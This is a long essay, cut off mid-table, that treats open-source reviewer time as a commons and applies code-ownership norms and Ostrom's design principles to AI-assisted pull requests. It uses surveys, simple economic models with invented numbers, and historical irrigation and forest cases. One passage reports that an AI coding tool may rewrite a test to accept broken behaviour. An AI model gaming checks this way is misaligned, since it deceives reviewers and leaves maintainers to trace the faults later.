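# Code ownership and commons governance as a model for accountability over AI-authored changes

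## Shared repositories, code ownership and Ostrom's rules for a commons

Open-source software has code that anyone may read, copy and change. A project usually keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that also holds the history of every change. A small number of people have write access, meaning permission to change the repository directly, and everyone else proposes changes. The project's maintainers decide which changes to accept and are responsible for the code afterwards.

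Until recently, the person who proposed a change had usually written it by hand. Many proposals now come from people who produced some or all of the code with an AI tool, and many of those people are new to the project. When such code breaks, it is often unclear who should answer for it. Two older sets of norms are relevant to this problem. Software developers have long practised code ownership, which ties pieces of code to particular people. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012), who shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics, described the rules that fishers, herders and farmers used to sustain shared resources over long periods without handing them to the state or dividing them into private plots.

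### One change, from proposal to repair

Suppose a user of a calendar library notices that it gives February 2100 one day too many. She copies the repository, finds the faulty rule, corrects it, adds a test and opens a pull request, which is a request for the project to review and merge her change. So far she has done almost all the work. She had to find the fault, learn how that part of the library works and write a fix that fits the existing code. An AI tool can do most of this for her.

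Next, someone who knows the library has to read the change. Even if the project's automatic tests all pass, the reviewer still has to work out what the contributor intended, whether the new rule breaks anything else, and whether the new test would catch the old fault. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, takes changes as patches sent to mailing lists rather than as pull requests on a website, but the stages are much the same. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Followthrough*, a guide to what happens after submission, reviewers ask what it will be like to maintain the code in five or ten years. The guide also describes reviewing as hard and rather thankless, because people remember who wrote kernel code but seldom who checked it. The contributor also spends time at this stage, answering comments and revising, but the reviewer spends more, and the project gets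 none of the reviewer's time back if the change turns out to be useless.

Merging a change can take one click on GitHub, but it can also create work for maintainers and other developers. In the Linux kernel, a patch first enters a subsystem maintainer's collection, then a combined test version, then the main version. At each stage it may conflict with other developers' work in progress, and they and the maintainer have to resolve the conflict. The maintainer has also taken on a liability of unknown size, because the code is now part of what the project promises to keep working.

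Repair comes last and can go on for years. After a merge, more people run the code and report bugs. Kernel developers expect the author to fix regressions (things that worked before the change and no longer do) as soon as possible. If the author will not or cannot, and nobody else steps in, the developers will almost certainly remove the patch before the release is stable. Code is harder to remove once other code depends on it. After that, if the author has left, a maintainer has to repair code that someone else wrote.

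Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, trace what happens to an unchecked AI-generated pull request. They define AI slop as output that looks competent, took little effort to make and leaves the checking to others. The developer who submits it saves time and adds to a public count of contributions. A reviewer then has to notice that the tool has rewritten a test to accept broken behaviour, and if no reviewer does, a maintainer has to trace the regression later. Making code easier to write doesn't reduce the work for either of them. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries and found that 77.8% had seen the number of pull requests needing review increase since AI-authored ones became common in their projects. The researchers recruited some of the participants from repositories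 already known for such pull requests, so the figure is probably higher than it would be for software as a whole.

### Three things that "ownership" can mean

Developers use "code ownership" to mean at least three things: that a person wrote the code, has authority over changes to it, or is accountable for it.

Authorship is the easiest to measure because Git, the program behind most repositories, records who last changed each line, so a researcher can work out what share of a file each person wrote. Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025), in *Automated Code Review Assignments*, count anyone who contributed at least 5% of a file's lines as one of its owners. A non-owner, in the strict sense, is a contributor who wrote none of the code in the repository at the time of measurement.

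A GitHub project can assign authority over changes by adding a file named CODEOWNERS, in which each line pairs a pattern of file names with one or more accounts. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that when someone opens a pull request that changes a matching file, GitHub automatically requests a review from those accounts, all of which must have write access. The request doesn't block a merge unless an administrator turns on a separate setting that requires a code owner's approval. Any one of the listed owners can then give that approval.

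Linux has a comparable file called MAINTAINERS, and being listed in it carries duties. The Linux kernel documentation's *Feature and driver maintainers* requires maintainers to review every patch that touches only their driver, however trivial, and to ensure that crashes, data loss and other severe problems are fixed promptly. The file is explicitly "not a list of credits", which the kernel keeps separately. Maintainers also have no veto, and other developers will bypass a maintainer who needlessly blocks good work.

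Contributors usually accept the duty to answer for their code through a sign-off, a signed statement that they have the right to submit it. In the Linux kernel, the sign-off refers to a standard text called the Developer Certificate of Origin. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* prohibits AI agents from adding a sign-off because only a human can legally make that certification. The human who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

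It is less clear what "full responsibility" means a year later. A sign-off cannot make anyone read their email. The kernel community's main hold over authors is their reputation with other developers. Linux kernel documentation warns that developers remember people who lose interest in their code after the merge, and will judge their next patch on the assumption that they won't be around to maintain it. This is a real penalty for authors who plan to send another patch.

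When people wrote code by hand, the three ties usually led to the same person, because writing a change forced the contributor to learn how the surrounding code worked. That knowledge let them answer a reviewer's questions and fix what later broke, and people who did that for long enough tended to receive authority. The kernel's guidance treats the author as the "most natural and common choice" of maintainer, because the author knows the code intimately. Its red flags for a candidate include never having written to the mailing list and having written none of the code.

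Even before coding agents arrived, the people with authority over code in large projects were often not the people who wrote it. Of the 10,287 individual code owners whom Lulla and colleagues identified in popular GitHub repositories, 79% were not among the hundred most frequent contributors to their repository. That figure somewhat overstates the gap, since a person can write most of one small directory and still rank low in a project with thousands of contributors. But the researchers also looked up ten such owners by hand, and six had made no changes between 2022 and 2024. These owners are often reviewers or representatives of an organisation. Still, the project had chosen them and given them write access, so it at least knew whom to ask.

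Passing contributors are not new either. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier count by Pinto and colleagues in which 48.98% of contributors to popular GitHub projects were casual and supplied 1.73% of the changes. Most people who fixed one bug by hand and never came back still understood the fix when they sent it.

An AI-assisted change from a newcomer can break that last link, between having written a change and being able to answer for it. An AI-assisted change is one submitted by a person who produced some or all of it with an AI tool. In the calendar library example, suppose the contributor has never read the library's code. He pastes the complaint about February 2100 into a coding agent and submits the result under his own name. The repository's history will show him as the author. He has no authority over the file, but he may have signed a statement that makes him responsible for the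 change. If a reviewer asks why the correction is in one function and not another, he may only be able to offer a second answer from the tool. Two of the three ties, authorship and responsibility, are then in order on paper, but he doesn't understand the change. An agent-only change comes from an automated account with no person named as author, and nobody is responsible for it even on paper.

Using AI does not by itself lead to any of this. A newcomer can lean heavily on a tool and still check and understand every line, and a maintainer of ten years can use the same tool on code she knows by heart. But a reviewer cannot easily tell from the submitted code whether the contributor understands it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey paper on the same kind of review, traces the difficulty to modern code review's assumption that each change has an identifiable human behind it who can understand,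 explain and maintain it. Changes that raise this doubt are also common. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source repositories, found that 67.5% of pull requests made by humans together with AI came from non-owners.

Some reviewers have started to ask who will be responsible for AI-authored changes. Before they begin reviewing an AI-authored pull request, 41.8% of the practitioners whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed want evidence that a known human will maintain the code, and 32.2% look for an explicit statement of ownership. One respondent wrote, "I now ask who will own the change after merge."

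Survey respondents also considered the same eight kinds of change twice, once as human work and once as AI work, with all automatic tests passing both times. For a refactor, which reorganises code and should not change its behaviour, 52.3% said they were likely to accept the human version without further explanation, and 19.7% said the same of the AI version. The AI question always came second and was worded a little differently, so the researchers treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of authorship. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and they may act differently when many pull requests are waiting.

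### Goods that run out, and Hardin's pasture

A project needs reviewers' time to accept anything from outsiders, and that time is a shared resource that can run out. Economists classify goods by how hard it is to keep people from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. A loaf of bread is a private good, because the baker can refuse to hand it over and only one person can eat it. A weather forecast is a public good, because it is hard to keep from anyone and one person's use leaves no less for others. A common-pool resource is hard to keep people from using, like the forecast, but each use depletes it, like the bread. Fisheries, forests and groundwater are the standard examples.

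Open-source code is close to a public good, because downloading it doesn't use it up. A project has limited time and expertise for checking proposed changes, so this reviewer capacity looks much more like a fishery, where each catch leaves less for others.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the best-known argument about such resources in his 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons". A herder who adds an animal to a pasture open to all keeps the whole gain from it, while every herder shares the damage from overgrazing. Each herder therefore does best to keep adding animals. Because they all reason this way, they ruin the pasture together, although none of them wants to.

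Many of Hardin's readers concluded that the solution had to come from outside, with either a government imposing limits or a market parceling out the land. Ostrom replied that Hardin had described a resource with no rules and mistaken it for shared resources in general. Whether anyone can be kept out and whether use depletes the resource are properties of the resource, separate from whether its users have rules. Unlike the prisoners in game theory puzzles, herders can talk to each other, agree on limits, watch one another and punish cheats. Field cases from many countries showed that users of shared resources had often done so.

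Ostrom did not claim that they always manage it. She and her colleagues found that the gloomy prediction was fairly accurate where people do not know one another and cannot communicate well enough to build agreements.

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that successful groups had in common, but gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. She did find more general regularities, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she set out eight "design principles", features of institutions that had sustained common-pool resources for a long time. The name misled some readers, because the fishers and farmers had not worked from a list of principles. She later wondered whether "best practices" would have been a better term.

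1. Boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. Fit: the rules suit local conditions, and what people take from the resource is in proportion to what they put in.
3. Collective choice: most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitoring: those who check the resource and its use are users themselves or answer to the users.
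5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start small and grow with the seriousness and repetition of the offence.
6. Conflict resolution: users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. Recognition: governments respect the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Nesting: where the resource forms part of a larger system, small groups govern locally and wider bodies handle what crosses between them.

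Monitoring doesn't require an inspector. On irrigation canals near Valencia, in Spain, farmers took water in turn, and the next farmer waited nearby for the one before him to finish. He had a strong reason to notice if his neighbour kept the gate open too long, and watching took very little effort. Ostrom illustrated graduated sanctions with Japanese villages that held forests and meadows in common. A guard who caught someone cutting out of season might ask for a little cash or some sake. The village could ostracise and eventually banish a villager who kept defying the rules.

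Both arrangements depend on people who will be back. The Valencian farmer needed water from the same canal, beside the same neighbours, at the next rotation, and banishment frightened a villager because he had a house and fields to lose. Long-standing kernel developers have a similar stake in their project, so a reputation for abandoning code can hurt them. A person who sends one AI-assisted change to a project he has never used may not need anything from it again, and it is unclear whether rules made for people with a lasting stake can govern him.

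## The theoretical argument: reviewers' time as a commons

In a repository, Ostrom's principles have to protect reviewer capacity, since the code itself doesn't run out. Nadia Asparouhova's *An alternate ending to the tragedy of the commons* similarly distinguishes using code from producing it, which she thinks often does use something up. She also wrote *Working in Public* (2020), a book about open-source maintainers, under the name Nadia Eghbal. According to *notes on eghbal working in public* (2020), the book treats developers' attention as the shared resource, which people draw on when they contribute.

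A contribution differs from a catch of fish because the contributor gives the project code while taking reviewers' time, which can leave the project better or worse off. The *AI Tool Use Policy* of LLVM, a large open-source collection of compilers and related tools, calls the harmful case of unreviewed AI output an "extractive contribution", because the sender extracts design and review work from the maintainers.

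Ostrom distinguished a resource system, such as a fishery, from the units people take from it, such as tons of fish. For a repository, the units are hours of review, and the system is the group of people able and willing to review. Unlike uncaught fish, unused hours can't be saved for next month. But the group can shrink if overworked volunteers leave, and it takes years to train someone who knows a large codebase. Baltes and colleagues count four other shared resources that AI slop damages: the integrity of the code, public knowledge such as tutorials, trust between collaborators, and the supply of future developers. Most of these also depend on review, since bad code mostly gets in when nobody has checked it properly.

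### When a change is worth submitting

A small model shows why cheaper writing can overload reviewers. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Let *p* be the chance that maintainers merge a change, *b* the contributor's private benefit if they do, and *c* the cost of writing it. A self-interested contributor will submit when *pb* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*b*.

Each review also takes reviewer time worth *r*, whether or not the maintainers merge the change, and a merged change is worth *V* to everyone other than the contributor. A submission is worthwhile overall when *p*(*b* + *V*) > *c* + *r*. It is worthwhile for the project alone, leaving out the contributor's *b* and *c*, when *pV* > *r*.

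Now suppose that *b* = 3, *V* = 5 and *r* = 1, and that an AI tool reduces the effort of writing from 2 to 0.1.

| Lowest chance of merging at which... | By hand (*c* = 2) | With an AI tool (*c* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| the contributor submits | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| everyone together breaks even | 0.375 | 0.14 |
| the project breaks even on the review | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When people wrote changes by hand, the effort deterred some contributions that would have been worthwhile overall. A change with an even chance of merging would have produced an average net gain of 1 for everyone together, but the contributor would have lost 0.5 by writing it, and so had no reason to. With the tool, writing takes so little effort that people have reason to submit changes that are harmful overall. Someone whose change has a one-in-ten chance of merging gains 0.2 on average by submitting it, while everyone else loses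 0.5.

The project's break-even point stays the same because reviewing a submission takes as much work as before. But the tool lowers the quality of the worst submissions. When contributors wrote changes by hand, even the least promising submission had a two-thirds chance of merging and was well worth reading.

In this model, making changes easier to write can help or hurt a project, depending on how many it can review. Suppose there are 300 possible changes, with their chances of merging spread evenly from zero to one. Before writing gets easier, contributors submit 100 of them, and the project reviews them all and merges about 83. Afterward, they submit 290. If the project could review all 290, it would merge about 150. But if it still has time for only 100 reviews and can't tell in advance which changes are promising, it will merge only about 52. Crowding doesn't solve the problem by itself,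 because contributors would still submit about 273 changes even if they took into account that a reviewer may never reach theirs.

The model makes several other assumptions:

- Contributors know their chances. Someone who can't read the code they are submitting probably doesn't, and may well be too optimistic.
- Every review costs the same, and maintainers merge only changes worth having. In practice a large change takes longer to check, and some merged changes cause damage later.
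- Contributors gain nothing from a change that maintainers reject. In fact, a pull request may add to a visible record of activity even if it fails. If that record is worth just 0.1 to the contributor, it covers the whole cost of writing with the tool, and the filter disappears.
- Reviewers are equally accurate however busy they are.

*Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) drops the last of these assumptions in a model of scientific journals, where unpaid reviewers are also scarce. The model has one elite journal with room for a fixed share of all papers. Each author has a rough idea of how good their paper is, and submits if the chance of acceptance times the reward exceeds the cost of submitting. The least confident author who submits therefore has a chance of acceptance equal to the cost divided by the reward, which is the same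 *c*/*b* rule as above.

The new element is feedback. When submissions increase, editors have to ask more of their best reviewers or use less accurate ones. Less accurate review gives weak papers better odds, so more authors submit them, and the load increases again. Something similar could happen in a repository if tired reviewers let more weak changes through. The parallel isn't exact, because a journal fills a fixed number of places and can raise its standard, whereas a project can merge as many changes as it likes or none. The cost of submitting in the journal model also includes delayed publication elsewhere. Still, only the ratio of reward to cost matters in that model, and the tool in the example above raises that ratio from 1.5 to 30.

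One response is to restore some of the cost of submitting. *Honest signaling in academic publishing* (Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues, 2021) works out when a submission cost separates good papers from poor ones. The cost has to fall between the expected gain from submitting a poor paper and the expected gain from submitting a good one. With the invented numbers, a good change with a 0.6 chance of merging is worth 1.8 to its contributor, and a poor one with a 0.1 chance is worth 0.3, so any cost between 0.3 and 1.8 would keep out only the poor change. The old cost of 2 kept out both, and the new cost of 0.1 keeps out neither. No cost will separate good changes from poor ones if reviewers can't tell them apart.

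The effort of writing a change can also separate good contributors from poor ones if the poor ones need more of it, and writing code by hand probably had this effect. Somebody who understood the calendar library could fix its leap-year rule in an afternoon, while somebody who didn't might need a week. A coding agent cuts both times to almost nothing.

*The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) examines what editors can learn from submissions when writing takes little effort. In one of the related models it reviews, by Lopez-Lira and Seyfi, well-chosen fees can prevent the losses from an AI-driven rise in submissions. Fees are awkward for open source, since the project would be charging people for offering it free work, and a fee that is small for a company may be too high for a student. Tiokhin and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions can also keep authors honest, without charging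 them. A limit makes contributors choose their best change, but only if they can't get round it by opening another account.

### What effort used to tell reviewers

The effort of writing a change put some people off, and it also gave reviewers information about those who went ahead. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) describes review as an investment that maintainers make under uncertainty and with limited time. They have to decide whether a change deserves their attention before they know how good it is. In the past, they could take the work behind a plausible patch as evidence of two things.

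The effort behind a patch was evidence about both the change and the contributor. Someone who had found the right file, followed the project's conventions and written a test had probably done enough to make acceptance likely. Even if a newcomer's patch was weak, the effort showed some interest in the project, so mentoring them might benefit the project later. The developers of Zig, a programming language, make this argument for their ban on AI-assisted contributions. They treat the review of a first pull request as an investment in someone who may become a regular contributor.

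The second kind of information can be worth more than the patch. Using the invented numbers again, suppose one newcomer in fifty becomes a maintainer, and a new maintainer is worth 50 to the project. Each first review then has an expected return of 1, which makes up for all the time it takes, even if the reviewer rejects the patch. If an AI-assisted submission gives no indication of whether the contributor will stay, the code alone has to justify the reviewer's time.

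Robles and German argue that AI weakens both signals, and that reviewers can no longer reliably restore them by asking questions. A contributor can use an AI tool to write the description, the tests, the replies to review comments and the revised patch. A reviewer may exchange six messages with a contributor and still not know whether that person has understood any of them.

This argument fits what maintainers say about their work, but Robles and German drew it from earlier research and projects' written policies. They did not measure how well effort predicted good code or long service. Effort was certainly an imperfect signal, because requiring it favoured people who had spare time or wrote English easily, and discouraged some who had a useful fix but couldn't turn it into a patch. Robles and German recognise this, and one of their principles is that policies shouldn't exclude people for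 whom AI makes contributing possible.

If effort no longer distinguishes one stranger from another, reviewers will rely on something else, and a familiar name is the easiest thing to look for. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) derives this result for scientific papers: when writing a paper takes less effort than checking it, reviewers ration their attention by the author's reputation. A maintainer who does the same saves time, but a newcomer who wrote a careful patch by hand then waits in the same queue as people who pasted a bug report into an agent.

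### Vibe coding and the supply of maintainers

Projects also need their existing maintainers to stay. Many maintainers gain a reputation, job offers or customers for paid services from having users. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of what happens to these benefits when users work through AI agents. "Vibe coding" here means that a person describes the software they want and an agent builds it, choosing and combining open-source packages. The person may never learn which packages the agent used.

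In the model, a developer bears the cost of building a package before knowing how good it will be. The developer then learns its quality and releases it as open source if the reward from its users will cover the cost of packaging and maintaining it. Users choose a package and then decide whether to use it directly or through an agent.

AI makes existing packages easier to use, and since developers build new software out of old software, this makes development cheaper. But people who work through an agent don't read the documentation, report bugs or come across the maintainer's paid services. Koren and colleagues assume that the maintainer's reward depends entirely on direct users, so if 70% of users switch to agents, the reward per user falls by 70%.

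If only developers use AI and everyone else still comes to the project directly, developers start more projects and the average quality of released packages rises, although the number released stays the same. Once ordinary users switch as well, the loss of reward outweighs the savings. At 70% adoption, the number of released packages falls to 30% of its earlier level. With the parameter values that Koren and colleagues prefer, their formulas also imply that users are about 36% worse off, despite having better tools.

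This result arises because the assumed fall in the reward per user is more than six times what AI's savings could offset. At 70% adoption, AI cuts the cost of development by about 12%, so the reward per user could fall by about 11% without reducing the number of developers who start projects.

The model assumes that maintainers' rewards depend on direct use of their software, so the weight this argument deserves depends on whether that is true. Some evidence supports it. The creator of Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages, reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, while more people than ever were using the toolkit. This is one business, and its revenue may have fallen for other reasons too. Maintainers paid by a company or a foundation grant would lose much less. Koren and colleagues calculate that if agent users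 contribute nothing, about 84% of maintainers' income would have to come from sources like these to keep the number of new projects at its old level.

Koren and colleagues' model has no pull requests or reviewers, and it treats each package as the work of a single developer. Baltes and colleagues cite it for the claim that vibe coding erodes the norms that make contributions worth reviewing, but the model doesn't include such norms. It explains why there may be fewer people to review contributions, while the submission model explains how contributors can use up the available review hours. Limiting pull requests would help protect those hours but would do very little about a decline in the number of reviewers.

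### Ostrom's principles applied to AI slop

Baltes and colleagues apply Ostrom's work most directly to this problem. They started with 1,154 posts in 15 discussions on Reddit and Hacker News, a technology forum, in which developers used the phrase "AI slop". One team described 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. Since people who use that phrase are usually complaining, the posts are better evidence of how the problems arise than of how common they are. The researchers then grouped possible remedies under Ostrom's eight principles.

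The middle column below follows an earlier version of their proposal. The right-hand column, which is not theirs, lists what each principle assumes about the people who use the resource.

| Principle | What Baltes and colleagues propose | What it presupposes about users |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Tools attach a record to all code of what the model produced, what a person edited and what a person wrote unaided | The group can tell who its users are and turn others away |
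| Fit | Team leads stop rewarding the number of pull requests and track review effort, defects and rework instead | People who take from the resource also put something in |
| Collective choice | Teams set their own norms for using AI, instead of taking orders from management | Users stay long enough to care about the rules and help change them |
| Monitoring | Tools flag risky edits, such as changes to tests, and present code in pieces that a reviewer can inspect | Users can watch one another cheaply and have a reason to |
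| Graduated sanctions | A first offender walks the reviewer through the code line by line, and repeat offenders lose the right to merge | The same person comes back under the same name and has something to lose |
| Conflict resolution | Written rules settle when a reviewer may refuse a change as unreviewable and who owns a later fault | Both sides want to go on working together |
| Recognition | Projects and universities remain free to set their own AI policies | Users form a group that can make rules for itself |
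| Nesting | Tool developers, team leads, company leaders and educators act together | Users belong to small groups within larger ones |

A person who sends one AI-assisted change to a project and never returns meets few of these conditions. One proposed sanction, losing the right to merge, is a serious penalty for an established developer, but a newcomer never had that right. The walkthrough is more effective with newcomers because they must complete it to get anything from the project, but it also takes an hour of the reviewer's time. Asparouhova drew a similar condition from Ostrom's book, which is that communities can govern themselves if their members trust one another and have a long-term interest in the place.

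The proposals suit a software company better than an open repository. A company knows who its developers are, sees them again the next day and can affect their careers. Baltes and colleagues consider companies as well as open source, and several of their remedies are for team leads. But employees often can't change the rules that matter most. Some developers in the discussions complained that management had required them to use AI and then counted the resulting pull requests as output. So companies meet the conditions for sanctions fairly well but often fail on collective choice.

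The nesting row also fits Ostrom's meaning only loosely, because a call for four professions to act together doesn't create small groups within a wider body.

Baltes and colleagues have since changed a central part of their proposal, which relied on marking AI-generated code. The version accepted for publication instead requires evidence with every contribution, whatever its origin. This is a better fit for a commons of reviewers' time, because a label shows how code was made but doesn't make it quicker to check, and contributors who want to avoid scrutiny can leave it off. Robles and German similarly consider disclosure useful for transparency but too weak to show that a contributor owns the work, and would ask for a rationale, tests and a willingness to answer questions.

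The change also accounts for improvements in AI. Better tools could reduce slop without solving the problem, because total review time grows with the number of contributions. Good ones need reading too, as the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool, found when sound AI-assisted reports replaced the bad ones. Requiring evidence can reduce the time each review takes, but a project that receives five times as many good changes will still run short of reviewers.

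### Boundaries and forks

The lawyer Kyle Mitchell, in *Common-Pool Pushovers*, objects to how open-source advocates use Ostrom. They like her principle of clear boundaries, he argues, but turn it into a principle of welcome, in which membership means belonging and never excludes anyone. Ostrom meant a defined set of people with permission to use the resource. Mitchell counts five cases in her book that lacked clear boundaries, of which she classed four as failures and one as fragile. If open source means code that anyone may use, by her standard it is open access, the condition that Hardin described, and by definition it fails her first test, clear boundaries.

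This objection is right about the code, but it is less damaging if the resource is reviewer capacity, because an open-source licence gives nobody a right to a review. As *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) sets out, the licence guarantees that people may inspect, change and redistribute the software, while a pull request is only a request for the maintainers to accept a change. A project can let everyone use its code and still restrict who may submit to it. GitHub made this easier in 2026 by adding settings to disable pull requests or limit them to collaborators. It later added caps on pull requests from people without write access, with exemptions for contributors the project trusts.

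Mitchell's criticism does apply to the boundary in the earlier proposal by Baltes and colleagues. A record of which lines came from a model separates one kind of code from another, but Ostrom's principle is about who may use the reviewers' time. A limit on pull requests also doesn't cover bug reports, security reports and requests for help, which take up the same maintainers' time. A project that stops listening to its users will miss real faults.

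A boundary that keeps strangers out of a project may also reduce its supply of future reviewers, since most maintainers were strangers once. A fishery doesn't have this problem, because excluding strangers doesn't reduce the number of fish that hatch next year. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) warns that projects that close themselves to survive a flood of AI-generated contributions cut off the people who would have replaced departing maintainers, and then slowly shrink. Maintainers under pressure could easily misjudge this trade-off, because closing brings immediate relief while the damage would take years to show. A partial boundary, such as a cap for newcomers or a rule that someone trusted must vouch for them first, still gives newcomers a way to join.

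Another objection is that people who dislike a project's rules can leave by forking it, which means copying the repository and developing it separately. Herders don't have this option because they cannot copy a pasture. If leaving a project is this easy, Ostrom's account of people who have to find a way to live together may seem irrelevant.

But a fork copies only the code and its history. Unless the person who forks can persuade reviewers to move, the new project starts with one maintainer and no spare capacity, so reviewers' time remains scarce. Forking does change how some of the principles work. Exclusion is a milder penalty than in a Japanese village, because the excluded person keeps a full copy of the code. Maintainers who know that a large group of contributors could leave with the code also have a reason to listen to them, which partly makes up for contributors' lack of a vote.

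Coding agents may make private forks more common. Someone who needs the leap-year fix can have an agent apply it to their own copy, and reapply it after each new release, without asking anyone for a review. Maintainers would then have fewer changes to review, but other users would still have the bug.

### The cost of watching

Monitoring may be the hardest principle to apply to code review. The farmers near Valencia used up no water by watching one another. In a repository, the monitors are the reviewers, and they have to review at least part of a change to find out that it isn't worth reviewing. Monitoring therefore uses up the time it is meant to protect. A reviewer who catches a bad change also gets little in return.

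LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* requires a human author to attest that a contribution is worth the time it takes to review. In the submission model, this is the project's threshold, *pV* > *r*. But the contributor makes this attestation, and can benefit from submitting changes well below that threshold. A maintainer has to look at the change to know whether the attestation is true.

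One reply is that refusal can take much less time than review. Under a draft of the rule, *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, a maintainer who judges a change extractive should paste in a standard response, add a label and stop there. The contributor then has to explain why the change deserves attention. Other reviewers can see the label and move on, which saves them the time of assessing the change themselves.

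Suppose a full review still takes 1 unit of reviewers' time, but a first look takes only 0.2 and always shows whether a change is worth reading to the end. If one submission in ten is worth it, the project spends 2.8 units to find and review that one, instead of 10 units on ten full reviews. If submissions increase until only one in fifty is worth it, the project spends 10.8 units, more than full reviews of the original ten would have taken. The first look will also be wrong at times, especially with AI slop, which by definition looks competent.

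Projects can move more of the checking to contributors, because reviewers' time is the scarce resource. Automatic tests can reject some changes before anyone reads them, and a contributor can supply a way to reproduce the bug or a short explanation of why the fix belongs in one function and not another. This evidence helps only if it is quicker to check than the code and harder to fake than the patch. A way to reproduce the bug usually meets both conditions, but a written explanation may not, because the tool that wrote the patch can also write the explanation. With AI reviewers, the first review could take almost no human time, but someone on the project would still have to decide how far to trust them.

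## Field studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems

Like code reviewers, the farmers and villagers in Ostrom (1990) had to take time from other work to monitor. For example, they could not farm on days they spent guarding a forest. They reduced this burden partly by paying guards and partly by arranging the work so that cheating was easy to see.

### Who watched, and who paid them

Törbel is a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people, which the anthropologist Robert Netting studied in the 1970s. Families there own their fields and gardens but share the high pastures where their cows spend the summer. A rule from 1517 forbids any citizen to send up more cows than he can feed through the winter, and Netting found it still in force. A local official fines anyone who exceeds the quota and keeps half the money. Checking takes him very little work, because the herdsmen already count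 each family's cows on arrival to work out its share of the summer's cheese. Ostrom calls the fines substantial but doesn't give a separate amount for a second offence.

Ostrom's account of Japan relies on the political scientist Margaret McKean, who studied three villages north of Mount Fuji. These villages closed their common forests and meadows except on set days, so anyone found there at another time was plainly breaking the rules. Most villages hired "detectives" who patrolled daily in pairs on horseback. In some, this was among the most prestigious jobs a young man could have. In others, all eligible men took turns, and one village had no patrol but let anyone report an offence.

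A detective could keep the cash and sake he demanded from an occasional offender. The village kept whatever the offender had cut, and the offender had to pay the village a further fine to get back his tools and horses. That fine could be very low or extremely high, depending on how serious the offence was and how quickly the offender made amends.

The detectives also used their judgement. One detective from Hirano remembered finding thirty people in a closed commons, including the heads of leading households. They were cutting poles for their vegetable trellises because they thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save the crop. The village fined them but let them pay the fine as a donation to the school. The detective knew these people and could see why they had done it. A maintainer who receives thirty pull requests from new accounts doesn't have that knowledge.

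On the canals near Valencia, farmers elected an executive officer called a syndic every two or three years. He had to own and farm land on the canal. He appointed the guards and "ditch-riders" who patrolled the water, and the farmers paid them. The farmers monitored the ditch-riders, and the syndic could lose his post if he distributed the water unfairly. Disputes went to a court of syndics that met on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. It used no lawyers and ruled immediately, and the syndic of the canal in question took no part in the decision.

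The best figures on fines come from Castellón, which had a similar system. Its surviving fine books record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of these cases and farmers the rest. The accuser received a third of each fine and the syndic the other two-thirds. The rules allowed heavy fines, but the actual fines were a few pennies at most.

Ostrom used these books to estimate how often farmers cheated. About 1,000 households would each have had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally, or 25,000 in all. The books list about 200 such offences, a rate of 0.8%. Guards must have missed some, but even if they caught only a quarter of the offenders, the true rate would have been about 3%.

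In Castellón, two-thirds of the people fined in a year appeared only once in that year's book of fines. A small fine and some embarrassment may have been enough to stop them from breaking the rules again, or guards may have caught people only occasionally. Fines varied with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means, but Ostrom doesn't mention higher fines for repeat offenders. The evidence from Castellón therefore supports close monitoring with low fines more than it supports fines that rise with each offence.

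Historians have since challenged the wider picture of Valencia. *Not only peasants* (2017), an article on its medieval and early modern canals, notes that the three deputies the Favara canal community appointed in 1493 were all knights and lords. The community's rules of 1597 needed the approval of the kingdom's governor. The article concludes that these communities are not examples of institutional continuity or autonomous self-government. Peris-Albentosa (2014) similarly argues that the city and the crown both took part in decisions about water. If these historians are right, Valencia is a poor example of users making their own rules without interference. The figures from Castellón are less affected, because guards and farmers reported one another's offences regardless of who made or approved the rules.

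Ostrom explained why people monitored one another partly by pay and partly by what they learned from it. In her account, most users will follow a rule as long as most others do, and nobody wants to be the only one who does. A farmer who checks on his neighbours benefits even if he catches nobody, because he learns whether it still makes sense to comply. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a stranger's change learns much less, because the stranger may never submit another.

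### Counting successes and failures

Ostrom called her list of principles "quite speculative" and would not claim that any of them was necessary. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined how well 91 later studies supported the list. Two people scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the lower score stood where they disagreed. The average was 3.73, a little below "moderately supportive". Nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, so much of the criticism came from abstract argument.

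The more useful part of the review covers 77 cases, each a community or group of communities managing a shared resource. For each case, the researchers recorded whether management had succeeded over the long term or clearly failed, and whether each principle was present or absent. They left an entry blank if the original author hadn't said. They split some principles in two, so that having monitors is recorded separately from having monitors who are users or are accountable to the users.

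| Principle | Succeeded with it | Succeeded without it | Failed with it | Failed without it | Cases for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users | 31 | 2 | 8 | 22 | 53 to 10 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 29 to 13 |
| Monitors are present | 32 | 3 | 10 | 18 | 50 to 13 |
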